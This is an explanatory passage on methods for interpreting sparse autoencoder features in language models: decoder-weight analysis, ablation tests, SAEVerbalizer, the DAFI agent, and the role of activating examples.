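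A feature is classed as semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". By output scores, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. For Gemma-2-9B, the share falls from 50% with lenient cutoffs to 10% with strict ones. The spelling criterion also makes features that promote related but differently spelled words, such as the names of seaside resorts, less likely to qualify.

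The pattern across layers changes less with the cutoffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features match input tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. The share of features that match output tokens starts low and rises to over 50% in the last layer. If these scores reflect what the features do, activating examples should be most informative for features in early layers, and the tokens they promote should be most informative for features in late ones. Gemma-2 doesn't show this division, probably because it uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

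The weights can also reveal an effect that neither examples nor promoted tokens show. Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens. In each attention head, a token's query determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and its key determines how much later tokens draw on it. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key weights. They found that some features concentrate a head's attention on a few other features, and some attract attention from many. For example, a hypothetical feature of the second kind might mark the end of each sentence so that later tokens can attend to it, but its activating examples would show only full stops.

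To check these predictions, Liu and Deng set features to zero and measured what changed. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of the token it was predicted to promote most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a control feature active on the same token. Removing a feature that seemed to direct attention typically changed attention at least nine times as much as removing a control.

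The controls had decoder directions of about the same length, but Liu and Deng don't mention matching their activations. An intervention removes the direction multiplied by the activation, and the tested feature was always at its peak. Its contribution was therefore probably larger than the control's, which would explain some of the difference. A second weakness is that they apply the model's normalisation to one feature at a time, although the model normalises its whole internal state at once.

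### Having a language model interpret a direction

*SAEVerbalizer*, the method by Meng and colleagues that has a language model describe a feature's decoder direction without examples, adds the direction while the model processes a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the internal state at one token of the prompt, n is the average length of such states, and v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. With the usual α of 0.2, the added vector's length is a fifth of n. The later layers then generate the description.

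Meng and colleagues trained these layers on up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia. For new features, a language model judged whether each generated description agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. Without training, Gemma 3 27B reached about 2% agreement. Agreement on a general set of features was 36% after training on 1,500 descriptions and 52% after training on 48,000. It was 81% for features that the SAE's training had prioritized. With 12,000 training descriptions, agreement on the general set fell from 48% for features at layer 16 to 25% at layer 53.

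The trained model can describe new features without a corpus scan. It can also describe combinations of features, which a list of examples for each feature can't show. When Meng and colleagues added the direction of a feature for love and enthusiasm to that of a feature for coffee, the model described the sum as "love of coffee". This suggests that the model has learned something general about directions rather than a separate description for each feature.

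However, *SAEVerbalizer* is poorly suited to finding effects that examples don't show. A feature's decoder direction determines what it contributes to the internal state, but an explainer wrote the training descriptions from activating examples. SAEVerbalizer therefore learns to predict what a reader of those examples would write. If Neuronpedia described the war feature as bidding in a competitive context, the answer "war" might count as an error. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that matching these descriptions doesn't prove a new description correct.

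In selected cases, the generated description seems better than the one on Neuronpedia. One feature was consistently most active on the word "forever". *SAEVerbalizer*'s description was "forever", while Neuronpedia's was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". But "forever" still describes the feature's input, not its effect.

### An agent that links input to effect

*From Input to Output* presents DAFI, a language-model agent that describes a feature in three parts: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. For example, if a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", DAFI might describe the relationship as mentions of cats making affectionate language more likely.

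The agent revises each part for up to ten rounds until all three pass a test. For the input, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't. At least 80% of each group must behave as predicted. For the effect, the agent changes the feature's value in texts that activate it and records which tokens become more or less likely. The output score is

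(increases that the description covers − decreases that it wrongly covers) / total increase

Suppose an intervention raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers the first two, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The description "words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both meet the minimum of 0.5. A language model then rates the proposed relation from 1 to 5, and the relation needs at least a 4.

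On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4% for input, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, which tests only input descriptions. It scored 66.7% for output, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The comparison with TokenChange is uneven because DAFI keeps revising its descriptions to raise these scores, while TokenChange gets one attempt. DAFI also used about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per feature, over 150 times as many as TokenChange. At that rate, describing a whole SAE with 16,384 features would take over 12 billion tokens.

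A test separate from these scores gives DAFI some support. When the researchers used DAFI's results to choose features for steering Gemma-2-2B towards given concepts, the steering scores were 23% better overall than without selection.

DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's examples or from its own scan of the vocabulary in short templates. For a single feature, this scan requires the model to process about 595,000 tokens on average, compared with 4.7 million for the corpus search on Neuronpedia. The saving disappears when there are many features, because some need further scans of their own. For 100 features, the total was 8.8 million tokens. The two methods break even at

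(4,718,592 − 511,988) / 82,742 ≈ 51 features

where 511,988 is the size of the shared first scan and 82,742 is the average for further scans per feature.

DAFI found reliable descriptions of both input and effect for 215 features. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of these features. For example, one feature was active on building materials and promoted "mortar" and "limestone". For another 64%, the concepts were different but related, as when a feature active on mentions of tourism promoted "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". For the remaining 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of these features was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

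These figures probably overstate how often examples would mislead a reader. Someone who saw a feature activate on trucks might well guess that it promotes "freight" and "loading", but DAFI counts this as a change of concept. The boundary between the categories is also uncertain, since human raters reached 70% agreement.

DAFI's description of how a feature's inputs relate to its effect is the least secure part of its results. The agent can measure which tokens activate a feature and which tokens an intervention promotes, but whether the two make sense together is a matter of judgement. One feature was active on "alone" and promoted "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". DAFI concluded that mentions of isolation evoke strongly negative feelings. This is plausible, but a language model could also have found a plausible link between two unrelated lists. Two researchers mostly agreed with the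 automatic ratings of these relations, which shows that people find them convincing too.

### What examples add to weights and interventions

The best argument for activating examples is that they show when a model uses a feature on real text. Weights show what a feature would do if it were active, but not how often or where it is active. For instance, examples show that the war feature is active in texts about takeovers and culture wars, while a reader who saw only the tokens it promotes would expect it in military history.

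Interventions can also create situations that never occur in practice. In their output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues set a feature's value by hand at every token of a neutral prompt. The feature may never naturally be active throughout such a text, so the model's response may not be what the feature normally causes. Setting a feature to zero where it is naturally active avoids this problem, but it requires a text that activates the feature.

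For this reason, the newer methods still rely on examples in places. Liu and Deng can classify features without a corpus, but they took the texts for their interventions from the strongest examples on Neuronpedia. DAFI's final input score was also slightly higher when it started from Neuronpedia's examples (91.4%) than when it started from its vocabulary scan (88.5%).

A neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word more likely to start with a capital, or it might help the model count sentences. A list of the tokens it promotes might reveal the first effect but could miss the second, because a sentence count needn't promote any token until the text calls for the number. From the examples, a researcher would know to set the neuron to zero at a full stop in a real passage. If the next word became less likely to start with a capital, that would support the first explanation. To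 test the second, the researcher could set the neuron to zero at one full stop in a five-sentence passage and check whether the model then counted four sentences.
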